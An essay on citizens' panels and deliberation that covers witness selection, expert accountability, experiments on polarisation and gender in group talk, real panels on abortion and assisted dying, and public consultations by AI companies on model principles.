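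Panel members can choose some of the witnesses. At first they may not know what they need to hear, and they may ask for people who already agree with them, so it seems best to start with a prepared list and let them add to it. In 2016, South Australia held citizens' juries on a public inquiry into the nuclear industry and on whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste. The organisers picked the first witnesses, and the jurors could choose later ones from a list of contributors to the inquiry.

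Even organisers who want balance may struggle to get it. The organisers of three juries on wind farms in Scotland in 2013 and 2014 planned for each jury to hear one neutral witness, two supporters and two opponents. They approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, and one of the seven was a member of the project's oversight board, chosen because they could find nobody else. Paying witnesses and letting them appear by video would probably help.

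An accurate briefing can still mislead by what it leaves out. A booklet might give the drug's average benefit but not the share of patients who gain nothing from it. The organisers could ask a supporter and an opponent of the drug to correct the same draft, and print any disagreement the two can't resolve. Deliberately holding information back can also create distrust. The Southampton team first described its technology through examples at sea, so that members would think of uses in cities for themselves. They did, but in the two weeks before the next session a minority came to suspect a hidden agenda.

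A facilitator can favour one side by her choice of speakers or by the mistakes she lets pass. In the acoustic sensing panel, a couple of members confidently made false statements about the technology, and nobody corrected them. No witnesses came to the second day of the Scottish juries, but two organisers acted as "information officers" who could remind members what the witnesses had said. Ideally such a person has no stake in the result, and the organisers record the discussions so that an outsider can check her conduct.

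Whoever drafts the report can present a hesitant majority's view as a firm recommendation. Reber (2025) points out in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that people are much better at evaluating a translation than a summary of a political debate that should reflect every opinion. The panel's members are in the best position to judge the summary because they were there. They should vote on its final wording, and those who disagree should be able to add their reasons in their own words.

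### How far witnesses sway members

Drury et al. (2021), in *Deliberative Quality and Expertise*, say that the information members receive seems to be pivotal to their preferences and recommendations. They cite Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer's study of an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest. Goodin and Niemeyer questioned the dozen or so jurors at the start, after they had inspected the road and heard witnesses, and after they had discussed what to recommend. Most of the change in the jurors' attitudes came before the final discussion. This suggests that whoever controls the information has more influence than whoever chairs the debate. But the jury was small, and the discussion may have had less effect because it came last.

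In March 2021, researchers in Finland organised an online panel on measures to contain Covid-19, with more reassuring results. They tested whether an expert's field, or the order in which members heard the experts, affected how members' views developed. Members learned a good deal and changed their opinions, but neither the field nor the order had a systematic effect, so members evidently did not just follow whoever spoke first or last.

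However, everyone in Finland had lived through a year of the pandemic, so these members could test what they heard against their own experience, which people who have never heard of acoustic sensing can't do. Changing the order of the witnesses is also different from leaving one out, because if nobody from a hospice speaks to the health panel, its members may never learn what they missed.

### "Lay experts"

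Dalgleish and colleagues wanted to compare how people learn from peers and from career researchers, so they tried having ordinary people introduce the subject. They recruited two "lay experts", who had taken part in an earlier public discussion about research policy but had never heard of acoustic sensing, and paid them £250 in total. A researcher briefed the two, and they read about the technology's uses at sea. At the first workshop, they gave one group of members a five-minute introduction and answered questions, while the researchers introduced the subject to the other group.

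Someone who has just learned a subject may remember what confused her, and panel members may find it easier to admit to her they are lost. But she may not know when she is wrong, and the people who briefed her still influenced what she learned. The panel's final votes can't show which introduction worked better, because all the members questioned researchers at the second workshop.

The researchers were also the panel's main experts, and they didn't seek speakers for and against acoustic sensing. They defended this by saying the panel was meant to guide early research, not to decide whether anyone should use the technology. In hindsight, they thought that giving members a say in whom to invite might have reduced suspicion. A health service could adapt the idea by asking someone from NICE's earlier workshops to explain where the money for a new drug comes from, with an accountant in the room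 to correct mistakes.

### A philosopher in the room

A philosopher can offer a panel weak moral expertise without claiming to know the answer. If two of a member's principles conflict, she can point this out and ask which one he would give up. She can also work out how a rule would affect people nobody has mentioned. For example, a rule that dying patients come first would make a patient who is in constant pain but not dying wait longer. If the panel can't decide between the drug and nursing, she might suggest an option it has overlooked, such as letting each patient choose. She would go too far if she told the members which rule was right and implied that her training had shown it.

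Holst (2023) reviews research on philosophers who advise governments in *Worries About Philosopher Experts*, and reports that they have helped committees describe moral choices more precisely. She also thinks they are prone to ignore the details of a policy, recommend things no government could do, and stick to positions they have defended in print. Those who want further appointments have a motive to please ministers.

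In *Malleable Morality*, Simana (2023) argues that the moral judgements of experts who advise on health policy may come mainly from intuitions that respond, often subconsciously, to the social setting. If so, a philosopher advising a panel could adopt its members' prevailing view while believing that she had reached it by reasoning. She could write down her argument before meeting the members so that they can compare it with what she says later.

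Critics of ethics advice worry most about depoliticisation, the turning of a political dispute into a matter for supposedly neutral experts. For example, a minister who doesn't want to defend cuts to home nursing could refer the question to an ethics committee and then announce that the ethicists had settled it. People who disagreed would seem mistaken, when they might simply have different priorities. Holst thinks philosophers can make this problem worse. Scientific advisers may make a conflict between interests look like a question of efficiency, while philosophers may make it look like a question with one right ethical answer.

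But Holst also sees an advantage in philosophers' habit of stating their value judgements openly. A panel can argue with someone who says that comfort matters more than length of life, but it may not notice that a QALY formula assumes some value for *u*. This is a good reply as long as the members are free to reject the philosopher's advice. She would mix philosophers with people from other disciplines, avoid leaving an ethical assessment to a single "wise man", and place some ethics bodies in parliament, so that elected politicians remain responsible for the decision.

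Reber would bring philosophers in earlier. He helps to direct Democratic Commons, a project on how AI can assist citizens' participation online, for instance by translating or summarising what people say. Its philosophers first defend a set of democratic principles, then derive questions and indicators from them to guide the project's sociologists and computer scientists. Reber distrusts philosophers who give opinions on every subject, and a philosopher in this role would not tell anyone what to think about dying. But principles of fair discussion are values too, and members are less likely to notice them than a philosopher's speech, so the organisers should publish the principles and let members object.

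### Holding experts to account

Panel members can't repeat a clinical trial to see whether a witness is right. Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, argue that people who aren't experts need institutions that give experts reason to be careful and honest. They describe three groups of mechanisms:

- Rules for experts' behaviour, such as basing advice on research where it exists. Organisers can exclude people who have a stake in the matter or a record of bad work.
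- Review of experts' judgements by other specialists, people from other disciplines, officials, parliament and the public. Experts should have to say what they do not know.
- Better conditions for reaching a judgement, especially working in groups with varied views, since a person working alone tends to look for arguments that support what she already thinks.

Under these rules, a statistician who told the health panel that the drug adds two months would have to say who pays her and how uncertain the figure is, and a second statistician would check her work. If the second agreed only because she trusted her colleague, without examining the data herself, the panel would have heard only one independent opinion.

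Holst and Molander also discuss ways to make expertise more democratic, such as using lay people's knowledge, opening experts' evidence to the public and giving lay people some influence over who advises. They think each could improve the advice or make it worse. Publicity, for example, may expose an error but can also make experts less frank with one another. Holst sees a case for putting the quality of advice first when making an expert body more democratic would clearly damage that advice, because good advice is the main reason for having the body. That seems right for questions about survival times, but less convincing for questions about the worth of a month of life, since nobody can show that the experts' answers to those are better.

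### Lafont's objection

Even if the experts behave perfectly, a woman who wasn't on the panel may ask why she should accept its recommendation of nursing. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if governments simply follow such panels, other citizens have to defer blindly to people they did not choose and can't hold to account. Supporters of panels might answer that the members are people like the woman, so she would have agreed with them if she had taken part. Lafont replies that deliberation is meant to change members' minds, and once it has, they no longer think as the public does.

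Imagine a panel of 30 in which 18 members at first favour the drug and 12 favour nursing, the same proportions as in the public. By the end, eight of the 18 have switched to nursing and nobody has switched the other way, so nursing wins by 20 to 10. If the members resemble everyone else, about two-thirds of the public would also favour nursing after a similar discussion. But only eight of the 18 who first favoured the drug changed their minds, so an outsider who favours it would have about a 44% chance of doing the same. She would probably have ended up on the losing side, so she can't treat the panel's verdict as what she would have thought herself.

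Lafont would keep panels but use them to inform public debate and to challenge the majority or the legislature. A panel could show, for instance, how people's views change when they learn that paying for new drugs leaves less money for other care. Citizens would have new arguments to consider but no duty to obey the panel.

Hélène Landemore, whose *Open Democracy* (2020) argues for giving randomly chosen assemblies a central role in government, replies that people defer to elected politicians too. Few voters could explain how their MP voted on the health budget, let alone why. In her view, a panel can be legitimate if citizens have authorised the system that selects it, perhaps in a referendum, and if they can follow and challenge its work. Lafont's side can answer that parties announce their plans before an election and voters can remove an MP afterwards, while a panel's members never face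 a vote. This is a real difference, but a referendum on the panel's proposal would give voters back much of that control.

Other defenders deny that the deference has to be blind. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that people can have good reason to trust a panel, because its members have studied the question and are not seeking election. Since 2010, panels of about twenty Oregon voters have examined some of the state's ballot measures, and the state has printed their findings in the pamphlet it sends to voters. A voter who reads the panel's arguments is still thinking for herself, while one who looks only at how the members voted is deferring to them. Deferring may be sensible if she has no time to study the measure and has good grounds to think that the members studied it fairly.

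### Do outsiders accept the result?

In a survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere compared decisions that involved a panel with decisions that politicians made in the usual way. Political support was higher with a panel if the government fully adopted its recommendations, but lower if the government did not.

People also judge a panel partly by whether they like its conclusion, as Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger found when they asked Germans to assess imaginary citizens' forums. People who support panels in general may therefore stop supporting them when a panel decides against them on something they care about. The respondents also tended to prefer forums without binding powers.

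*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied people on the losing side of a decision. Its experiment asked 181 online workers about the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether firms should prefer domestic workers. It randomly varied whether people took part in a spoken interview with an AI system and whether they used a display of other people's views. The display positioned interviewees by their predicted support for a proposal. Users could listen to recordings of interviewees describing their own lives, and had to look at three people with different views. All participants then encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences.

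People who had used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, reported more trust, and thought people on the other side were more rational and more worthy of respect. They were not consistently more curious about others or more willing to engage with them. People may mind losing less if they have heard why others wanted something different, which suggests that a health service should publish its panel members' stories and reasons along with their vote. But the online workers had nothing at stake, and they weren't judging a citizens' panel from the outside. A patient who loses a drug he was counting on may find the decision harder to accept. And if moving stories would make people accept any decision, their acceptance isn't evidence that the decision was good.

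### Advice, agendas and binding decisions

| Power | What the panel can do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Make recommendations that officials may reject | Climate Assembly UK | Officials can pick the recommendations they already liked |
| Agenda-setting | Decide what parliament or voters must consider | British Columbia's assembly on voting reform, 2004 | Those who decide may not study the question as carefully |
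| Binding | Make the decision itself | Gdańsk, in Poland, where the mayor agreed to carry out recommendations with at least 80% support | Outsiders can't remove the people who decided |

The British Columbia assembly proposed a new voting system, and the province put it to a referendum in 2005. Nearly 58% of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because the government had required 60%. Voters made the final decision on a proposal that the assembly had chosen. Politicians who owed their seats to the old system might never have offered them that choice.

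This middle option seems to suit questions of value best, because officials can't ignore the panel and nobody has to treat its verdict as final. Holding a referendum on every cancer drug would be impractical, but a law could require parliament to debate the panel's recommendation within six months, vote on it, and publish its reasons if it rejects the recommendation. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council whose members are drawn by lot chooses the topics for citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament has to respond to the assemblies' recommendations.

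A binding decision is easier to defend if the question is narrow and a later panel can reverse it, as when members choose between two nursing schedules that cost the same. It is much harder to defend if patients will die before anyone can correct a mistake. Binding power also gives outside interests more reason to try to sway a panel. A drug company, for example, has far more to gain from a favourable witness list if the panel can order the health service to buy its drug. Checks on witnesses and wording should therefore become stricter as a panel gains power.

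## What do experiments and real panels show about who deliberates?

Strict checks on witnesses would achieve little if the choice of members had already decided the result. Researchers can test how much the members matter by giving the same question to groups with different members. Organisers of real panels usually pay for only one panel, so they can rarely make this comparison, and their results are harder to interpret.

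### Talking with people who agree

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. To make the members of each group more alike, the researchers sent away Boulder volunteers who liked Dick Cheney, the Republican vice-president, and Colorado Springs volunteers who disliked him. Groups of about six then discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members privately recorded their opinions before and after.

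The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Members of the same group also moved closer together in their private answers, so their agreement was not just politeness.

These results are a warning for anyone whose pool of volunteers leans one way, but the study isn't a good test of a citizens' panel because the groups had no balanced briefing, witnesses or moderator. It also had no mixed groups for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the change came from being among like-minded people.

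A 2012 experiment in Finland, reported in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013), filled both gaps. The researchers sent a survey on immigration to 12,000 adults around the city of Turku, scored the answers from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most in favour), and left out people near the middle. They then randomly assigned the people who came to the event either to a group that shared their view or to a group with four members from each side. Everyone heard the same short factual briefing. Moderators read out rules about giving reasons and respecting other opinions, and stepped in if somebody dominated the discussion or withdrew from it.

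In the mixed groups, opponents of immigration moved 1.79 points on average, from 4.33 to 6.12. In the like-minded groups, they moved 0.67 points in the same direction, although everyone they talked to had also started out opposed. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, the difference of about 1.1 points is probably due to the mix of people. The other 0.67 points can't have come from hearing supporters of immigration, so the most likely causes are the briefing and the moderated discussion. Some of it may also be a statistical effect, since people selected for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the second time.

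Supporters of immigration, by contrast, hardly changed their views in the mixed groups and became slightly more favourable in the like-minded ones, as Sunstein would have predicted. The researchers had tried to keep the briefing neutral, but its facts may have conflicted more with one side's beliefs than the other's. Or opponents may have felt awkward about expressing hostility to immigrants when the rules called for respect. We can't tell from the scores whether opponents learned something or just felt embarrassed.

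The researchers invited 183 people from each side. 121 supporters came, but only 86 opponents did, and the opponents who stayed away were more strongly opposed than those who came. A real panel on immigration could likewise miss the views of strong opponents. It would also be hard to predict from people's backgrounds who will become more extreme. In the same experiment, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found no difference in social background, thinking or emotions between members whose views became more extreme and those whose views became more moderate.

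Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for polarisation and domination in 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which a sample of the public reads balanced material, talks in small moderated groups and questions experts. They analysed 2,601 observations, each recording one group's opinions on one issue. They measured polarisation as movement of the group's average opinion towards the nearer end of a scale from 0 to 1. If a group's average support for a cancer drug rose from 0.6 to 0.7, the group would polarise by 0.1, and if it fell to 0.5, the group would moderate by 0.1. They measured domination as movement of the average towards the initial views of the group's men, or of its richer or better educated members.

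A study of discussion groups in Deliberative Polls found no routine or strong polarisation or domination. On average, the groups became very slightly more moderate and moved very slightly away from the views of their advantaged members. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, invented the Deliberative Poll and so had a stake in the answer, but the study covered an impressive number of groups. Deliberative Polls don't normally ask a group to agree on a verdict, which removes one source of pressure to conform. Individual groups could also have polarised strongly even though the average change was close to zero, which matters to a government that commissions only one panel.

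Luskin and colleagues add that becoming more extreme is not necessarily a mistake. They judge attitudes by what people would think if they were fully informed, and someone who is mildly against a cruel practice may be strongly against it once she knows the details. But they measured only how far groups moved, not whether they moved closer to that standard.

In a newer experiment, Jachimowicz and Puppe's *Deliberation in group decisions*, people divided real money between themselves and a charity. According to *Deliberation and Polarization*, an account of the experiment, 216 people took part and the charity was a local refugee organisation. Groups were either like-minded or mixed, and they either had to agree unanimously or adopted the middle proposal. Discussion moved every type of group towards a fairer division, and selfish people in mixed groups gave up the most. The effect disappeared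 when people decided alone again.

If this also happens on panels, a vote at the end of the last weekend may partly reflect how members behave around other people. In Colorado, by contrast, the change did show up in private answers. Organisers could check which is true of their own panel by asking members the same question at home a month later.

### Who speaks and who is heard

A panel can include the right people and still hear little from some of them. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested this with 470 people in 94 groups of five. They told members they would later earn money at a task, and asked each group to choose the "most just" way to redistribute the earnings. Members could let everyone keep what they earned, share everything equally, or guarantee a minimum income. The researchers randomly varied the number of women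 in each group and rolled dice to decide whether a group needed a majority or a unanimous vote. They recorded each member on a separate track and measured how many seconds each one spoke.

If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have had 20% of the time. The table gives the average shares in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Each woman, majority rule | Each man, majority rule | Each woman, unanimity | Each man, unanimity |
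|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

A lone woman spoke much less than the men under majority rule, but nearly as much under unanimity. Karpowitz and colleagues think that when a group needs everyone's vote, its members feel they should hear from everyone. Unanimity also helped a lone man, who spoke far more than his share. So women gained from larger numbers only under majority rule, and even then, three women out of five were not enough for women to speak as much as men.

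After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person. When women were in the minority, a woman received the most votes in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. About 28% would be expected under either rule if sex had made no difference, ignoring ties. When women were in the majority, a woman received the most votes in 73% of groups under majority rule and 53% under unanimity, compared with an expected figure of about 70%. Women therefore had much less influence than expected under majority rule when they were in the minority and under unanimity when they were in the majority. People who spoke more also received more votes.

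The mix of men and women also affected what the groups decided. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert, in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, counted words about children, families, the poor and the needy in the same discussions. Under majority rule, 19% of men mentioned children in groups with one woman, and 62% did in groups with four. The guaranteed income was $3,580 higher in groups with more women than men, after adjusting for the number of liberals. Under unanimity, there was no clear difference. The members had the same instructions and information about ways to redistribute income, so this is good evidence that a group's composition can change its decision about justice.

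This is still one experiment, with only six to ten groups for each combination of gender composition and decision rule. The researchers tested only for effects in the predicted direction, which makes those effects easier to find. They included only white, non-Hispanic participants to avoid mixing the effects of sex and race. Nobody moderated the discussions, and no group had equal numbers of men and women, so the results may not apply to a citizens' panel with balanced tables and a good facilitator.

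Other experiments support parts of the pattern. *Strength in Numbers* (Karpowitz, Preece and Stoddard, 2020) studied accounting students who worked in teams for a semester, and found that teammates saw lone women as less influential than women in majority-female teams. *Who Does the Talking Here?* (Hardt, Mayer and Rincke, 2024) found that men strongly dominated online audio chats in mixed teams of four, though the task did not favour either sex. These teams were solving problems, not discussing values, so the results are better evidence about who talks than about what a panel would decide.

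A closer comparison comes from Malawi, where villagers in groups of six discussed how to stop people cutting too much wood in community forests. In *Representation increases women's influence in climate deliberations*, Clayton, Dulani and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the number of women in each group. Each woman had more influence when women made up a larger share of the group, mainly because the men rated women as more influential. But groups with more women did not recommend different policies, according to *More Women, More Voice*, PoliSciData's summary of the study. In *Forest Loss in Malawi*, Kosec, Clayton and colleagues argue that a fairer discussion is worth having even if it doesn't solve the problem.

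A group's composition seems to affect who is heard more reliably than it affects the verdict. The verdict will change only if the people who gain influence want something different from the others. Men and women in a village may both want to protect the forest, in which case giving either group more influence wouldn't change the verdict. On a health panel, patients and taxpayers could disagree about how much a month of life is worth, and then it would matter a lot whether patients spoke for 5% or 20% of the time.

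Organisers can act on this without changing who is on the panel, by seating patients together so that none is the only one at a table, and by recording how long each person speaks. Women in the American experiment spoke longest in all-women groups, which gives some support to Nagel's idea of separate meetings for the people most affected. But a patient among healthy people may be in a different position from a woman among men, because the others may treat the patient as the expert.

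### Four panels on moral questions

Real panels have more time and better information than these groups had. The four panels below discussed abortion, assisted dying and the priorities of a health service. "Assisted dying" here means that a doctor gives patients the means to end their own lives or, in some proposals, ends their lives at their request.

| | Irish Citizens' Assembly | French citizens' convention | Nuffield Council's jury, England | NICE Citizens Council |
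|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and date | Abortion, 2016–17 | End of life, 2022–23 | Assisted dying, 2024 | Health priorities, from 2002 |
| Size | 99 citizens and a judge as chair | 184 | 30, of whom 28 voted | 30, with some replaced each year |
| Selection | Interviewers went door to door and filled quotas | Random telephone calls, then quotas | Letters to random addresses, then a draw within quotas | Public advertisements, then quotas |
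| Opinions at the start | Not used in selection, but campaigners could not join | Not used in selection | Organisers tried to match the public's attitudes | Not used in selection |
| Who chose the evidence | The chair and her staff, with expert advisers | A governance committee | The organisers, with outside advisers | NICE and its facilitators |
| Verdict | 64% would allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | 76% would allow some form of assisted dying | 20 of 28 would change the law to allow assisted dying | Different for each topic |
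| The wider public | 66% voted for change in a referendum | About 70% in favour in a poll | A majority in favour in most polls | No single comparison |
| What followed | Abortion law changed | National Assembly passed a bill in May 2025 | House of Commons passed a bill in June 2025 | NICE accepted some advice and rejected some |

The Irish assembly is the most famous of these, partly because its conclusion looked so close to the country's. Since 1983, the Eighth Amendment to the constitution had given a fetus a right to life equal to the pregnant woman's. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to replace it with a clause that let parliament regulate abortion. When the assembly had considered whether to keep the amendment as it was, 87% of members wanted change. By that measure, the assembly was about twenty points more liberal than the electorate. People often compare the referendum result with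 the 64% of members who would allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, but that question was less like the one voters decided.

Chance would limit such comparisons even if each panel were a perfectly random sample. The English result of 20 out of 28, or 71%, would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so it would fit almost any level of public support between 54% and 88%. The margin would be about 10 points for the Irish figure of 64% and about 6 for the French 76%. The English result is good evidence that a group of ordinary people could study assisted dying carefully and mostly favour it, but weak evidence about how large the majority would be if the whole country did the same.

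#### Members or evidence?

A panel's opinions can differ from the public's because of who joined or because of what happened to them afterwards. Organisers can separate the two effects if they record members' opinions on the first day. Suppose 45% of the public prefer nursing to the cancer drug, while 60% of a panel's members prefer it when they arrive and 70% do at the end. Recruitment accounts for 15 points of the final 25-point gap between the panel and the public, and what the members heard and said accounts for the other 10.

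Even this can't show whether the witnesses or the other members changed people's minds. To find out, organisers would need to draw at least two panels from the same pool and vary either the witnesses or the mix of members, while keeping the other the same. None of the four was set up this way.

The English jury came closest to controlling for recruitment, because its organisers considered volunteers' attitudes to assisted dying as well as characteristics such as age and ethnicity. Most of the public already favoured changing the law, so most jurors could be expected to favour it at the start. Critics are right that the jury leaned towards assisted dying from the beginning, but an evenly divided jury would have been less representative. The final vote is consistent with 24 hours of discussion having left the overall balance roughly unchanged. Some jurors may still have changed their minds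 in opposite directions, and many may have come to hold better reasons for the same opinion.

It is harder to rule out that the Irish and French panels were skewed from the start. An interviewer at the door has to persuade someone to give up several weekends to discuss abortion, and people who dislike the subject can easily say no. The Irish method also relied on the interviewers' honesty. In early 2018, it emerged that one recruiter had found seven replacement members through friends and family. They had attended only a meeting on referendums, held after the votes on abortion, so they can't have affected those votes, but the case shows how little of the recruitment outsiders could check.

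The French members met for nine weekends. The Irish members heard 25 experts, 17 organisations that campaigned or spoke for affected groups, and recordings of six women describing their own pregnancies and decisions. They also amended the ballot paper before voting on it, so the organisers did not fully control the options. Polls before the Irish assembly had found large majorities for allowing abortion in cases such as rape, but much less support for allowing it on request, so the assembly's support for abortion on request surprised many politicians. Information and discussion probably explain part of that support, since members learned how hard it would be to write a law that required a woman to prove rape. But nobody can say how much they explain, because there is no count of members' opinions on the first day.

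#### From verdict to law

In Ireland, a parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report and also recommended making abortion available on request, but only up to twelve weeks of pregnancy. The government published a similar plan before the referendum, and the law took effect in January 2019. The assembly may have influenced politicians more than voters. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. Politicians who had avoided the subject for decades could now say that a group of ordinary citizens had studied it closely and asked for change.

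The prime minister asked the French convention whether the rules on the end of life needed to change. President Emmanuel Macron had already said in his 2022 campaign that he favoured moving towards Belgium's law, which allows euthanasia. He promised a bill when he received the convention's report, but parliament was still considering it when he called an early election in June 2024. In May 2025 the National Assembly passed a new bill on assisted dying by 305 votes to 199, and it then went to the Senate. Deputies also passed a separate bill on palliative care, with no votes against. That bill reflected another of the convention's main demands.

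The delay shows that a clear verdict from a panel doesn't end the disagreement. The convention backed assisted dying by about three to one, and the National Assembly by about three to two. Deputies answer to voters and parties, and they had to consider the details of an actual law. The convention's report also gave the reasons of members who opposed assisted dying, so deputies on both sides could quote it.

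The English jury had no official role. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, organised it and published the first results in September 2024. The Labour MP Kim Leadbeater then introduced a bill to allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults with less than six months to live. The House of Commons passed it by 314 votes to 291 in June 2025 and sent it to the House of Lords. The jury should not be credited with this, because the prime minister had promised a vote before it met, and MPs also had polls, campaigners and their own consciences to consider.

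#### A standing panel

Unlike the others, NICE's Citizens Council lasted for years, and its members considered many questions. Several thousand people applied for the first thirty places. The recruiters excluded employees of the health service and of companies that sold to it, then used quotas to make the council resemble the population. This method was closer to an open invitation with quotas than to a civic lottery, so it probably attracted people who were unusually interested in health.

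The council's reports set out general principles instead of choosing between particular drugs. In 2003, the council said that NICE should not value people's health more or less because of their age, although age could matter if it affected how well a treatment worked. Surveys, by contrast, have often found people willing to favour younger patients. In 2006, most of the council's members accepted a "rule of rescue" for exceptional cases. This is the idea that a health service should try to save an identifiable person in immediate danger of death, even at a cost it would not normally accept.

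NICE adopted much of the council's advice on age but rejected a rule of rescue. It said publicly that it also had to consider the unidentified patients who would lose treatment if the money went to someone else. This is a serious reason, but the rejection means that council members had a say over the principles only when NICE's board agreed with them.

In 2008 the council also wanted NICE to take the severity of an illness into account, while the 2025 workshops preferred to use a severity weighting sparingly. The two groups were answering different questions, because NICE already gave extra weight to severity by 2025. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the public had changed its mind or that the new members had different values.

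Independent observers of the council's early meetings found that members spent surprisingly little time discussing the issues with one another. Members spent much of the meetings listening to presentations and doing tasks set by the facilitators. Even if the members had been a perfect cross-section of the country, a council that mostly listens can't show much about what such a group would conclude after deliberating.

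### Asking the public which values AI should follow

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to help write rules for a model's behaviour. A survey firm screened out people who knew little about AI and recruited about 1,000 American adults to match the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, but they could not reply to one another and heard no witnesses.

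The participants added 1,127 statements. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, selected those with broad support and turned them into a list of principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing list, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people. A small model trained on the public's list was less biased on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's list, and about as capable. Anthropic kept using its own list for Claude but later added a principle on disability rights. It also kept the final decision about which principles to use, and its staff wrote the much longer set published in January 2026.

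In August 2025 OpenAI published a similar exercise. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked a model's possible answers to difficult questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that participants mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided what to do. It changed some passages, postponed other changes and rejected a few. For example, participants were more willing to let models produce political material tailored to individuals on a large scale, but OpenAI refused to allow it, which may well have been the right decision.

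These exercises had many more participants than the English jury, so chance had less influence on the results. But a larger sample could not correct for the absence of people the recruiters never reached, such as those without internet access or, in OpenAI's case, those who could not take part in English. The participants also answered separately, so their answers are evidence of what they thought at first, but not of what they would have thought after hearing from someone who disagreed.
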